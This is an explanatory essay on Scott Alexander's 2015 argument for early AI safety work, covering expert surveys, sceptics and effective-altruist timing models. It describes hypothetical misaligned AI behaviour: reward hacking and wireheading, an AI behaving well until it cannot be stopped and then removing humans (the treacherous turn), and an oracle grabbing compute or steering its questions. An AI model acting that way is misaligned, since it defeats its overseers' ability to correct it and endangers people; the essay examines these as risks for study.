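# Scott Alexander's "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work" (2015)

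## The dispute over AI risk in spring 2015

Scott Alexander published *No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* on the blog Slate Star Codex in late May 2015. He argued that people should start at once on AI safety work, meaning research to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, even though most experts thought human-level AI was decades away. He wrote the essay in response to the argument in the comments on *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which he had published on the same blog on 22 May.

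Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist whose blog had a large readership (the 22 May post drew 517 comments). The blog covered psychiatry more often than AI, but Alexander had followed the subject of AI risk since about 2007. Alexander recalled that people who raised it then were usually told to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it.

Many of the blog's readers took an interest in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Effective altruists commonly apply three tests to a cause. Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Neglectedness is how little money and effort the problem already gets, which matters because they think the tenth researcher on a subject usually adds more than the thousandth. Tractability is how much progress extra work would bring.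 An important, neglected problem can still be a bad place to spend money if nobody knows how to make progress on it. Much of the 2015 argument about AI was over whether the problem was tractable and whether that would change in thirty years.

### A small field with a sudden gift

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI far more capable than people in almost every field and the danger it might pose. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking said publicly that they were worried. In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought some 70 researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to talk about AI safety for three days, and invited no reporters. Soon afterwards the institute issued an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial", with a longer document on research priorities.

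The letter was mild, and Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked news outlets for presenting it as a warning of doom. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, told the magazine that it was partly meant to calm the public. According to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"* (2015), the signers included Yann LeCun, Eric Horvitz and Oren Etzioni, all of whom journalists were quoting that spring as voices against the panic. Signing the letter therefore did not imply a belief that AI was an imminent danger.

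Within days Musk promised $10 million for research grants, to be distributed through the Future of Life Institute. This was a very large sum for a field that was still small. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, at about $1 million each. Musk's gift could have funded both for five years.

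### What the experts expected

Most of the dates people quoted in this debate came from one poll, which Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, published in short form in 2014, and described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Because the phrase "human-level" annoyed some researchers, they asked about a machine that could match or beat a typical person in most professions. Alexander and others read this as human-level AI. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also estimated how likely superintelligence was to follow within 30 years, and what the overall effect on humanity would be.

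| Group | Replies | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Superintelligence within 30 years after | Bad or extremely bad for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| Artificial General Intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek Association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| "Top 100" most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
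| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The years and the superintelligence figures are medians; the last column adds two average probabilities.

The headline year of 2040 depends heavily on people from the Artificial General Intelligence conferences, who are committed to building general AI and sent 72 of the 170 replies. They gave the earliest dates and were by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow. The "Top 100" group, with only 29 respondents, comes closest to what a newspaper reader would understand by "AI researchers", and its median was 2050.

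Müller and Bostrom also worried that their survey had missed skeptics, since people who think the whole idea is confused have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused on those grounds, calling it "a waste of time". To check, they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by email, and three answered. Those answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three people are too few to settle the matter. They also mention the awkward fact that predictions of advanced AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them.

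A shift from 2040 to 2050 only slightly weakens the case for early work, since both dates fall within the careers of people who were students in 2015. The 75% figure for superintelligence is less reliable. It is the median probability respondents gave that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, not, as Alexander reported, the share of researchers who believed it would. Among the most cited authors, the median was 50%.

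Etzioni later objected to Bostrom's reliance on opinion surveys and ran his own survey. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had missed why Bostrom's book mattered, because its importance lay in its explanation of the risk rather than its polling.

### Ng and LeCun

The two sceptics journalists quoted most were Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook. Their views differed, but articles tended to treat them as the same.

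Ng set out his view in a February 2015 interview with the news site Fusion, now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turns "evil". He thought human-level AI would need substantially different algorithms. As evidence from his own field, he pointed to translation systems, which had by then processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He concluded that humans must learn in some other way, which nobody had yet worked out.

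The interview became famous for Ng's comment that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He thought job losses to machines were a bigger worry. In a written answer that HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that we had not even landed on Mars yet.

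Ng's argument depends on whether the problem is tractable. He said he could not see what a researcher could do now about a hostile superintelligence, because it was so far in the future. He did not say that one would be harmless or could never exist.

LeCun's timescale was much shorter. In a February 2016 Facebook post that he labelled as not entirely serious, he wrote that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely and in any case not a risk for another few decades (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). He argued that robots could take over the world only if engineers made many stupid mistakes at once, which he compared to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to switch it off. On this view, ordinary engineering care already rules out the danger. This claim is stronger than Ng's in one respect, since it would hold even if human-level AI came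 soon.

LeCun was also concerned about hype. He had written in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades", meaning the field's cycles of inflated promises and collapsing budgets. According to a participant in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a March 2015 discussion on the forum LessWrong ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), LeCun argued in a talk that people should discuss the risk but not act on it yet, partly because the public already overestimated it.

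### "AI Researchers on AI Risk"

Alexander's post of 22 May replied to articles that set celebrities against experts. One was Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), which appeared after Gates had joined Musk and Hawking in voicing concern. The immediate target was *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), by the writer Ramez Naam, on Marginal Revolution. Naam pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers, and quoted four researchers who played down the danger: Ng, LeCun, Etzioni and Michael Littman of Brown University. Alexander called the selection cherry-picked and drew up a counter-list.

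Alexander's list of AI researchers concerned about risk named ten living people, plus Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, came first. He compared safety to the containment problem in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers treat as part of their own job. He also recalled that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), saw a significant chance of it within his audience's lifetimes.

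Alexander's list answered Naam's by showing that some serious researchers were worried. But Alexander included people with strong views on a near-term singularity "and/or" extreme risk, so a researcher could qualify by expecting powerful AI soon without fearing it much. Hans Moravec, for instance, looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs. David McAllester called self-improving machines incredibly dangerous, but he also expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to give researchers a good test bed, which is close to an argument for waiting. At the end of the post, Alexander thanked people at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for their help with it.

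A commenter called Harald K raised a different doubt, that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into the field, much as people who hope for life on Mars go into astrophysics. Alexander accepted this, provided the same critics did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, since the two rules together would leave nobody to trust. Another reader answered that both groups might well be untrustworthy, for separate reasons. That may be true, but it would leave the sceptical researchers with no special authority either.

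After making the list, Alexander argued that there was hardly a controversy. Sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic, but the leaders of the AI risk movement agreed with both points. Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, the outgoing director of MIRI, expected human-level AI significantly later than the researchers in the survey did. Alexander thought the camps were divided over "when we should start preparing", but he found little difference even there. He jokingly gave both sides the same position, that we should not panic or ban anything but should probably get a couple of bright people to start on the preliminaries.

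This was accurate for some of the sceptics. Selman had told Popular Science in January that research on superintelligence was a job for "a few people", which is almost the wording of the punchline. Horvitz, who ran a Microsoft research laboratory, compared the fear of a virtual receptionist taking over the world to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but he also thought that even a small chance justified some effort in advance. The description fits LeCun less well. Alexander quotes him as saying that we should think about the risk, "design precautionary measures" and set up ethics panels like those for genetics, and that there was "quite a bit of time". Read alongside the LessWrong report of his talk, this sounds as if he wanted committees more than a research programme.

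Ng did not share the joint position. He put the danger centuries off and said he had no idea how to work on it. He came closest a year later, but still did not recommend setting up committees on the question. Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference he did not object to other people starting them but did not want to be on one.

Legg's and Ng's estimates of when AI would arrive were at least a century apart, which undermines the claim that timing was not at issue. The expected date affects when to start safety work, and anyone who believed Ng's figure would lose almost nothing by waiting fifty years. Alexander had shown that a person can expect AI late and still worry about it, but it doesn't follow that the people who were not worried shared the survey's dates.

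Besides dates, Etzioni and Alexander disagreed about whether an AI would need a will of its own to be dangerous. Etzioni told readers that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy, and that a smart computer will not invent its own goals. Alexander replied that anyone who had read Bostrom would know this is the problem, because a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal can do harm without a will of its own. Two people who disagree about this will also disagree about what the couple of bright people should study. Near the end of the post, Alexander conceded that opinions differed seriously on how quickly to act, mainly because people disagreed about whether AI might go from human to superhuman ability too fast for anyone to deal with problems as they came up.

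A commenter challenged Alexander to give the short version of the argument for taking AI risk seriously. He replied with five steps, which ran from the eventual arrival of human-level AI to the conclusion that research should probably begin now. Hardly anyone disputed that such machines would come or that they would eventually overpower humanity, but Alexander reported that many commenters saw no point in worrying about it yet.

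## The argument of the post, step by step

The five-step answer to that commenter became the frame of *No Time Like the Present*. In the Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander gave each premise a credence, meaning how confident he was that it was true:

1. If humanity does not destroy itself first, it will eventually build human-level AI (above 95%).
2. Progress will continue after that, until AI is far above human level (above 95%).
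3. AI of that kind will in time be so powerful that human survival depends on whether its goals agree with ours (above 95%).
4. People can do research now that improves the odds of getting those goals right (around 50%).
5. Since they can start now, they probably should, because it is unwise to wait until the need is obvious (around 50%).

Alexander calls the problem in premises 3 and 4 goal alignment: making an AI system's goals ones whose pursuit is good for people.

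The chance that all five premises are true is a little over 20% if Alexander meant 50% for each of the last two, or somewhat under half if he meant 50% for the pair. He still recommended starting work because of the stakes. He argued that anyone who accepts the first three premises already believes that humanity faces extinction or worse unless somebody works out goal alignment, so it would be odd for them to call even looking at the problem a waste of resources.

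Alexander expected readers to object that his argument was like Pascal's Wager, which says that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of hell outweighs the inconvenience of going to church. A reader had already made that complaint in the comments on Slate Star Codex's list of worried researchers, and another had replied that the probability was not tiny if a good number of people in the field took the danger seriously. One chance in five is far larger than the tiny chance in Pascal's argument. But he did not estimate how much early research would help, so a reader could accept all his figures and still doubt that one more researcher would make a noticeable difference.

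To show how little people were spending on AI risk, Alexander claimed that the public had just paid the boxer Floyd Mayweather ten times more for a single fight than anyone had ever spent on it. The claim is roughly right. Before the fight, International Business Times' *Floyd Mayweather vs. Manny Pacquiao 2015* (2015) estimated Mayweather's pay at $180 million, and ABC7 New York later carried an ESPN report that put the total at $220 million to $230 million. A tenth of these figures is about $18 million to $23 million.

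For the other side of the comparison, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that all AI safety work in 2014 cost $1.75 million, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, show expenses of about $4.6 million for 2010 to 2014. Even if the Future of Humanity Institute had spent $1 million a year on AI since it opened in 2005, a generous assumption because it studied other risks too, and MIRI had spent a few million in its first decade, the total would still be under $20 million. Musk's $10 million would push it higher, but AI Impacts assumed that the researchers it funded spent nothing in 2015. The estimate also leaves out mainstream work on verifying and controlling software.

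Alexander wanted to rank AI safety with curing diseases, detecting asteroids and saving the environment, not merely above boxing, which is a low bar. To do that, he had to show that early work could achieve something. His commenters doubted it and compared AI safety to computer hacking, a big problem that nobody has fully solved. If Alan Turing had set out to solve hacking in 1945, they argued, he might have told people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them. AI safety work from 2015 might look just as embarrassing later.

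Alexander granted that it might, and replied that the early task is philosophical. Nobody in 2015 had to write the code that would control a future AI, but people could work out what broad kind of problem it would pose. This concedes a good deal, since technical work on existing programs might still become as obsolete as punch cards. The case for starting in 2015 therefore depends on finding problems general enough to apply to later machines too.

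### Three sample problems

Alexander's first example was wireheading, in which an agent stimulates or alters its own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Some people with electrodes in certain regions of the brain press the button that stimulates them thousands of times an hour, forget about love and money, and fight anyone who tries to take the button away. He also recalled, though he could not find the source, a program that bred code by keeping whichever versions scored best on a test. The winning code hacked the test and gave itself an absurdly high score.

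Alexander thought every system that learns from reward has this flaw, but that most are too weak to exploit it. In his example, an AI built to cure cancer finds where it records how much cancer it has cured and enters the largest number its memory can hold. Then it looks for more memory so that it can hold a larger number. A superintelligent machine could get that memory by turning everything else, including human civilization, into computers.

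GiveWell listed the same behaviour among its reasons for uncertainty about the danger, since an AI might pursue a bad goal mainly by hacking itself and setting its reward to the maximum, which need not threaten anyone. Its notes also quote Bostrom's opposite view, that a wireheading AI might convert much of the reachable universe into infrastructure. Which view is right depends on the AI's design. If its reward has a ceiling, extra memory is no use once it reaches that ceiling, but a machine that tries to make a number as large as possible can always use more. Even at the ceiling, a machine whose goal includes future reward has a reason to stop people from resetting it, much as the patients fought for the button.

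Alexander's claim that the flaw is universal also looks too strong. As he notes later in the essay, people can understand wireheading and feel no urge to have an electrode implanted.

Alexander used Pascal's Wager again as an example from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Under a standard rule, the agent weighs each outcome by multiplying its value by its probability. Suppose a stranger threatens an AI with enormous harm unless it hands over $1,000, and the AI thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the threat is real. An AI following the rule would pay whenever the threatened harm was worse than losing $1,000 trillion, and the stranger can name any harm he likes. A more intelligent AI would have the same problem, because it would only do the calculation more accurately. Alexander concluded that a good enough "hacker" could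 take over a galaxy-spanning AI with threats that had no credibility.

People mostly dismiss such offers, but nobody knows exactly how they do it. Alexander warned that most quick fixes create loopholes elsewhere. For instance, an agent that ignores every probability below one in a million will take a one-in-two-million risk of disaster ten million times. He added that a couple of dozen similar paradoxes might each need a separate solution.

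Alexander called the last problem the "evil genie effect", in which a machine does what its owner says, not what the owner means. In the 2015 *Avengers* film, the robot Ultron is told to bring peace to the world and decides to destroy all life. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, so a robot that followed it would have to take over the government and ban cigarettes, or lock everyone in safe stasis fields for ever. Alexander thought no order could be specific enough to prevent this unless the robot already wanted to do what people meant.

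McAllester's *AI Safety* (2024), a lecture for deep learning students, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calls such stories self-refuting. Pinker argues that they require a superintelligent machine that blunders over simple instructions, even though working out what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. This is a fair objection to Alexander's early worry that an AI might "seriously misinterpret natural language orders". It doesn't address the position he reached a few paragraphs later, that an AI may well understand what people mean but will not act on it unless somebody has built in the desire to. GiveWell put the distinction more clearly than Alexander did, locating the danger in the flawed goal rather than in any misunderstanding.

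Even an AI that tried to do what people meant would also face the problem that people often do not know what they mean. Americans, for example, were arguing about how to weigh safety against freedom on everything from gun control to large soft drinks. An AI with no grasp of such trade-offs might end world hunger by killing the hungry, or refuse to develop new crops because the pesticides could kill an insect. Utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing, is almost simple enough to program, but Alexander thought it led to paradoxes in extreme cases and would need a numerical value for everything in the world.

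### What the examples were meant to prove

Alexander drew four lessons from these problems. First, some of them affect whole classes of minds, such as everything that learns from reward, so researchers can study them without knowing the design of future AI. He would have been extremely surprised if that design involved neither learning from reward nor formal decision-making. Second, the problems are not obvious to most people. Third, somebody has nevertheless thought of them. Fourth, they suggest research that could begin at once, such as finding out why people resist Pascal's Wager and whether a formula could do the same, or whether researchers could design a mind that tried wireheading a few times and felt no need to continue.

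Alexander's examples give less support to pure thought than he implied. Researchers discovered wireheading by putting electrodes into brains, and the programmers in his anecdote discovered it when their code cheated. Pascal's Wager was discovered by thought alone, but by Alexander's own account nobody had found a general solution to it.

He suspected that critics pictured somebody in 2015 writing an artificial conscience that would be imported directly into an AI in 2075. The actual proposal was more modest, and he explained it with a story about spaceships. Suppose engineers build ships that approach the speed of light in 2100, and the fate of Earth then depends on having faster-than-light ships by 2120. Those engineers would be glad that physicists had long ago discovered relativity, which makes the speed of light a limit, and had sketched the Alcubierre drive, a theoretical way around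 it. Otherwise they might spend ten of their twenty years arguing about basic physics.

The story makes a good case for having the theory early. It helps less in deciding whether to fund the search for it, since the physicists who discovered relativity were not preparing for a spaceship emergency. Alexander also thought it "silly" to ask whether basic safety research was possible, because people had already done some. But most of the work he could point to only identified problems, and he admitted that the few answers so far were at a much lower technical level than the big questions. Identifying problems gives only initial support to premise 4, that research now will improve the odds.

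### Why not leave it to later researchers?

Alexander gave three reasons not to put off the work in the hope that later researchers, with real machines to study, will do it faster and better. One is the treacherous turn, Bostrom's term for an AI behaving well while it is weak and harmfully once people can no longer stop it.

Alexander introduced the problem of wireheading with the example of heroin. The drug affects rats much as it affects humans. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to develop a defence but never did, because no animal was clever enough to make pure heroin until the past century. A brain design that worked well enough in rats and cows became dangerous in a species that could do chemistry. Similarly, an AI that learns from reward might work very well at the level of a dog or a human, then go wrong once it became able to control its own reward.

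In Alexander's second illustration, an AI's goal of curing cancer stays the same, but its best method changes. While people can still shut it down, its best method is to research medicines, which people will support. Once they cannot, the most effective method may be to get rid of the people, and by then nobody can correct the AI.

David McAllester hoped that early general AI would be a safe test bed, which supports the opposite conclusion. In the passage Slate Star Codex had quoted, he added that this early period would give people time to think about the more dangerous ones after it. In 2024 he still considered current models safe, because they carry out an instruction and then wait for the next one. But he also thought AI with persistent goals was inevitable, because companies and armies would do better with it.

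The heroin example actually favours McAllester. Injecting a rat would have shown whether rats had this weakness, and testers can likewise give a weak AI access to its own reward and watch what happens. But a test bed could expose many design flaws and miss an AI that behaves well because people can still switch it off. Such an AI is much harder to catch, since good behaviour is what the testers hope to see.

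A hard takeoff, in which AI goes from subhuman to superhuman within days to months, would leave little time for tests. Alexander quoted Nathan Taylor of the blog Praxtime, who thought most debates about AI risk were really about whether takeoff would be hard or soft. A soft takeoff would last many decades. The argument for a hard takeoff starts with easy additions to a human-level AI. A calculator would give it instant arithmetic, Wikipedia would give it general knowledge, and extra storage would give it a perfect memory. With enough processors to run a hundred times faster, it would do a day's thinking in about fifteen minutes.

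Such a machine might then study computer science and improve its own algorithms. The improved version would be better at finding further improvements, and so on, a process called recursive self-improvement that I. J. Good had described in the 1960s. Alexander thought it would end either at some natural plateau or in superintelligence "in the blink of an eye". The step most open to doubt is the assumption that the machine could be sped up cheaply. Bostrom, in a passage that GiveWell quotes, thought a fast or medium takeoff more likely than a slow one, but he noted that the first human-level AI might need very expensive supercomputers, which its owners could not easily get more of.

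Alexander then suggested that even this might understate the danger. In his analogy, a species with two hundred eyes would dominate the world, but a hundred and ninety-nine eyes would be no better than two. Evolving more eyes is easy after the difficult first one, yet evolution might take an immensely long time to reach two hundred because all the numbers in between waste energy. Similarly, the rat's brain may already contain most of the difficult inventions, and evolution may rarely have scaled it up because large brains use a lot of energy and bring little benefit until their owners discover technology.

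As evidence, he wrote that humans evolved from chimpanzees in a couple of million years. The two species actually share an ancestor that lived some six or seven million years ago, but that is still a short time for a brain to change so much. He also pointed to dolphins, which he considered almost as intelligent as humans, though their last common ancestor with us was probably not much brighter than a rat. Either intelligence evolved separately in both lines or the ancestor already had most of what it requires. It could have evolved separately, since eyes have done so many times. He also cited a claim about recent selection for intelligence in one human population. That claim is contested, and Alexander himself qualified it with an "if", but his argument does not depend on it.

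If Alexander was right about brains, the first AI as clever as a rat would contain most of what engineers need for a human-level one, and the long warning period many people expected between the two would not exist. He had not seen anyone else make this argument. GiveWell credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom with a related one, that a fairly small gain in intelligence turned an unremarkable mammal into a species that transformed the planet. As an example on the other side, GiveWell noted that chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

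His last reason for starting now, which he called everyday ordinary time constraints, applies even without treachery or a sudden takeoff. The survey median for human-level AI was 2040, 25 years away. People had been thinking about Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a fully general solution, and it was only one of a class of problems. Alexander also cited the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where by his account leading researchers gave themselves two months to teach computers human language. He thought people who expected to solve goal alignment in a few years might be making the same mistake.

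The Dartmouth organisers were a little more careful than that. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten people for two months and hoped for "a significant advance" on one or more of several problems, one of which was language. They still greatly underestimated how hard those problems were. But if AI researchers habitually underestimate their own subject, human-level AI may also arrive late, which would leave more time for safety work. And 345 years without a solution could just as well mean that another 25 will not produce one.

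A simpler argument about uncertainty still holds. Nobody knew how long the safety problems would take to solve or how long people had to solve them, and if the problems proved slow, starting late would be a much worse mistake than starting early. A sceptic has to accept less for this reason than for the other two.

### What he asked for, and what readers said

Alexander wanted intelligent people in philosophy, AI, mathematics and neuroscience to work on AI safety and encourage their colleagues to take it seriously, which other writers called field-building. He did not want civilization to devote all its resources to the problem. He had heard from people in the field that money was no longer the main bottleneck after Musk's gift, and he doubted that publicity was either, since the typical viewer of a film about killer robots was probably doing more harm than good.

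This is hard to reconcile with the boxing comparison, which was a complaint about money. GiveWell reported that the Future of Life Institute had received over 300 grant applications totaling nearly $100 million, about ten times what Musk had promised. Not all of those projects can have been good, but many researchers evidently thought they could use the money.

Commenters on the earlier post had mostly left the first three premises unchallenged, but readers of the new essay objected to them straight away. One rejected premise 3, arguing that success in the world depends heavily on luck and on problems that nobody can solve just by thinking hard.

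The essay also got its own thread on LessWrong, *SSC Discussion*. One participant dismissed it as Alexander "stumping for my friends", which has no bearing on whether the argument works. Another called premise 1 misleading because it has no date. Someone could accept the premise but think it 99% likely that humanity will destroy itself before strong AI appears, and less than 1% likely that strong AI will arrive before the year 3000. That person would have no reason to worry in 2015. A third participant answered that people didn't usually disagree about timing, since most doubters did not believe that an AI would want to hurt anyone. The objector conceded that this was probably right, and that timing was just their own main disagreement.

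The concession was about what most sceptics think, and the logical point is still correct. Alexander could be more than 95% sure of premise 1 because "eventually" covers any length of time. Ng, who thought in centuries, could have agreed with it too. Alexander introduces the date only near the end, with the survey, and most of his argument from ordinary time constraints depends on that survey.

A participant who agreed with Alexander listed some objections that deserved better answers. People might install safety overrides, or make themselves smarter at the same pace as the machines. They might also build "tool AI", which carries out tasks without goals of its own. Tool AI is the most difficult of these objections for Alexander, because wireheading and the Pascal problem both concern agents that pursue goals. GiveWell noted that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky thought such tools could plausibly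 come before agents and change the whole situation for anyone preparing.

In the comments on the Slate Star Codex essay, one reader proposed a version of this idea, an "oracle" that only answers questions. Another replied that an oracle could answer better if it seized more computing power or arranged for people to ask it only easy questions. Someone then suggested ordering it to do its best with the resources it already had, but that would work only if the oracle interpreted the order as its owners meant it.

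## How effective altruists weighed early work against later work, 2014 to 2016

An effective altruist could agree with Alexander about the danger of AI and still want most of the research done later. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord took roughly that position in July 2014 in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His main example was AI, and he was writing about risks that threaten to kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

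Ord's reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a problem is, the harder it is to see what would help. He imagined a woman who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. It may later turn out that AI was not the most serious risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, that she should have worked on regulation, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord didn't blame her for lacking foresight, but he thought she could have achieved more by starting when the problem was closer.

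Some work loses value if people put it off, though. Ord called one kind course setting, which means checking whether a movement is heading the wrong way and correcting its direction. Another is self-improvement, such as taking a degree, which brings benefits for longer if it comes early in a career. A third is growth. Money invested at a few per cent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting early could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. (He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.) When the recruits are researchers, this is called field-building, which means spending effort now on training, funding and recruiting the people who will do the research later.

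Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He thought labour spent on growth, or on finding a better direction, might produce ten times as much value. He did not derive either figure from data. If he meant both figures to have the same baseline, which he left unclear, an hour of recruiting in 2014 could have been worth more than a hundred hours of research that year.

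Ord's remaining reason for starting early was serial depth. Some work has stages that must be done in order, so extra people cannot replace extra years. A skyscraper's tenth floor cannot go up before its ninth, no matter how many builders there are. Ord thought deep research might be similar, but he was less certain of this than of anything else in the essay. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. He could not say how many years ahead safety research would need to start, or whether the benefit of starting early outweighed the danger of working on the wrong problem.

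### Where Ord and Alexander disagreed

Ord and Alexander drew opposite conclusions from the same survey. Ord took its medians of 2040 and 2050 to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years off, and wrote, "That is a long time". He was thinking about how badly people choose which problems to work on. Alexander, who was thinking about how slowly people solve philosophical problems, called 25 years "not a lot of time".

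Ord would mostly have postponed the kind of research Alexander wanted from philosophers, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Alexander partly answered the problem of nearsightedness by picking problems that affect whole classes of minds, which makes researchers less likely to study the wrong part of AI. This choice doesn't help if other people would have solved the problems anyway, or if later tools make them easy. The treacherous turn challenges Ord more directly, because he assumed that people see a threat better as it gets closer. If AI behaves well until nobody can stop it, the closer view could be misleading.

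Alexander also wrote that every step finished now is one that nobody has to retrace during the "crunch period". This comes near Ord's idea of serial depth, but strictly it only means that early work saves time later. Alexander's spaceship story is closer to Ord's idea, since engineers who lack the basic physics cannot usefully begin on the engine. Research in philosophy and mathematics may well have longer chains of dependent steps than a business project does, but neither Alexander nor Ord estimated how long those chains are.

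Ord's caveats bring his position closer to Alexander's. He allowed that some specialist research might be needed early to find out whether a risk was credible. Early research could also give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, and he thought a movement that stayed abstract for too long would be extremely difficult to sustain. So a modest version of Alexander's programme could fit Ord's view, as a way of steering and enlarging the field. Alexander closes by appealing for recruits, which is growth in Ord's sense.

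People's reasons for starting early still affect which problems they should study. Someone who wants solutions ready by 2040 might reasonably spend years on Pascal's Wager, but if the main aim is to attract AI researchers, a problem those researchers recognise from their own systems would be a better choice.

### Cotton-Barratt's model

Ord mostly reasoned as if AI would arrive around the survey's median date. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt asked what follows from not knowing the date. If human-level AI arrives in 2060, many people will probably have worked on safety by then, and one more researcher in 2015 will hardly matter. If it arrives in 2030, the few people who worked on safety in 2015 will have done a large share of the work, and only they can prepare for an early arrival. Cotton-Barratt therefore thought that direct research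 aimed at early AI might be worth more than research aimed at late AI, even though late AI was more likely.

Alexander compared a "soon" case, in which people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with a "later" case, in which this happens in 20 to 70 years. He left out longer timelines because he thought current work would probably matter less for them.

The value of a little extra work on either case is the chance that the case arises multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. To estimate the second chance, he noted that nobody knew even roughly how hard the problem was. It might take ten researchers or ten thousand. He therefore assumed that each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of success. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of *x*, the total work the problem will receive before people need the answer, so one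 extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*. An extra year of research is worth ten times as much on top of 100 researcher-years as on top of 1,000.

He also adjusted for nearsightedness, since work done now is likely to be more relevant to AI that comes soon. Dividing the value of "soon" work by the value of "later" work gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where S is soon, L is later, p is the probability of the case, n is the relevance of work done now, and r is the total work the problem will receive. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the numbers. The last row of the table belongs to a second version of the model.

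| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time people need the answer, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the ratio for direct work is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra researcher would do about three times as much good by preparing for AI that comes soon.

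That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later, which Cotton-Barratt did not believe. His second version counts only this effect. It assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially, and that raising the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher from then on. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% adds the same chance of success whenever AI arrives. The comparison now depends on how much work each problem has already received, since a smaller total takes less work to raise by 1%. The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later case about one and a half times as valuable.

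Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere between the two versions. He concluded weakly that people should pay more attention to early AI. He concluded more firmly, in agreement with Ord, that work on late AI is useful mainly for the further work it attracts.

The inputs are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. Multiplying the lowest estimates for direct work gives 0.17 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.12, which favours the later case by a factor of eight. The highest estimates give 1.7 × 3 × 30, or 153. Probably nobody held all the lowest or all the highest views at once, but Cotton-Barratt conceded that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the conclusion. He also thought the model gave solid reason to believe that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude. That seems too confident when the top of the range is above a hundred, and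 he noted himself that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the results substantially.

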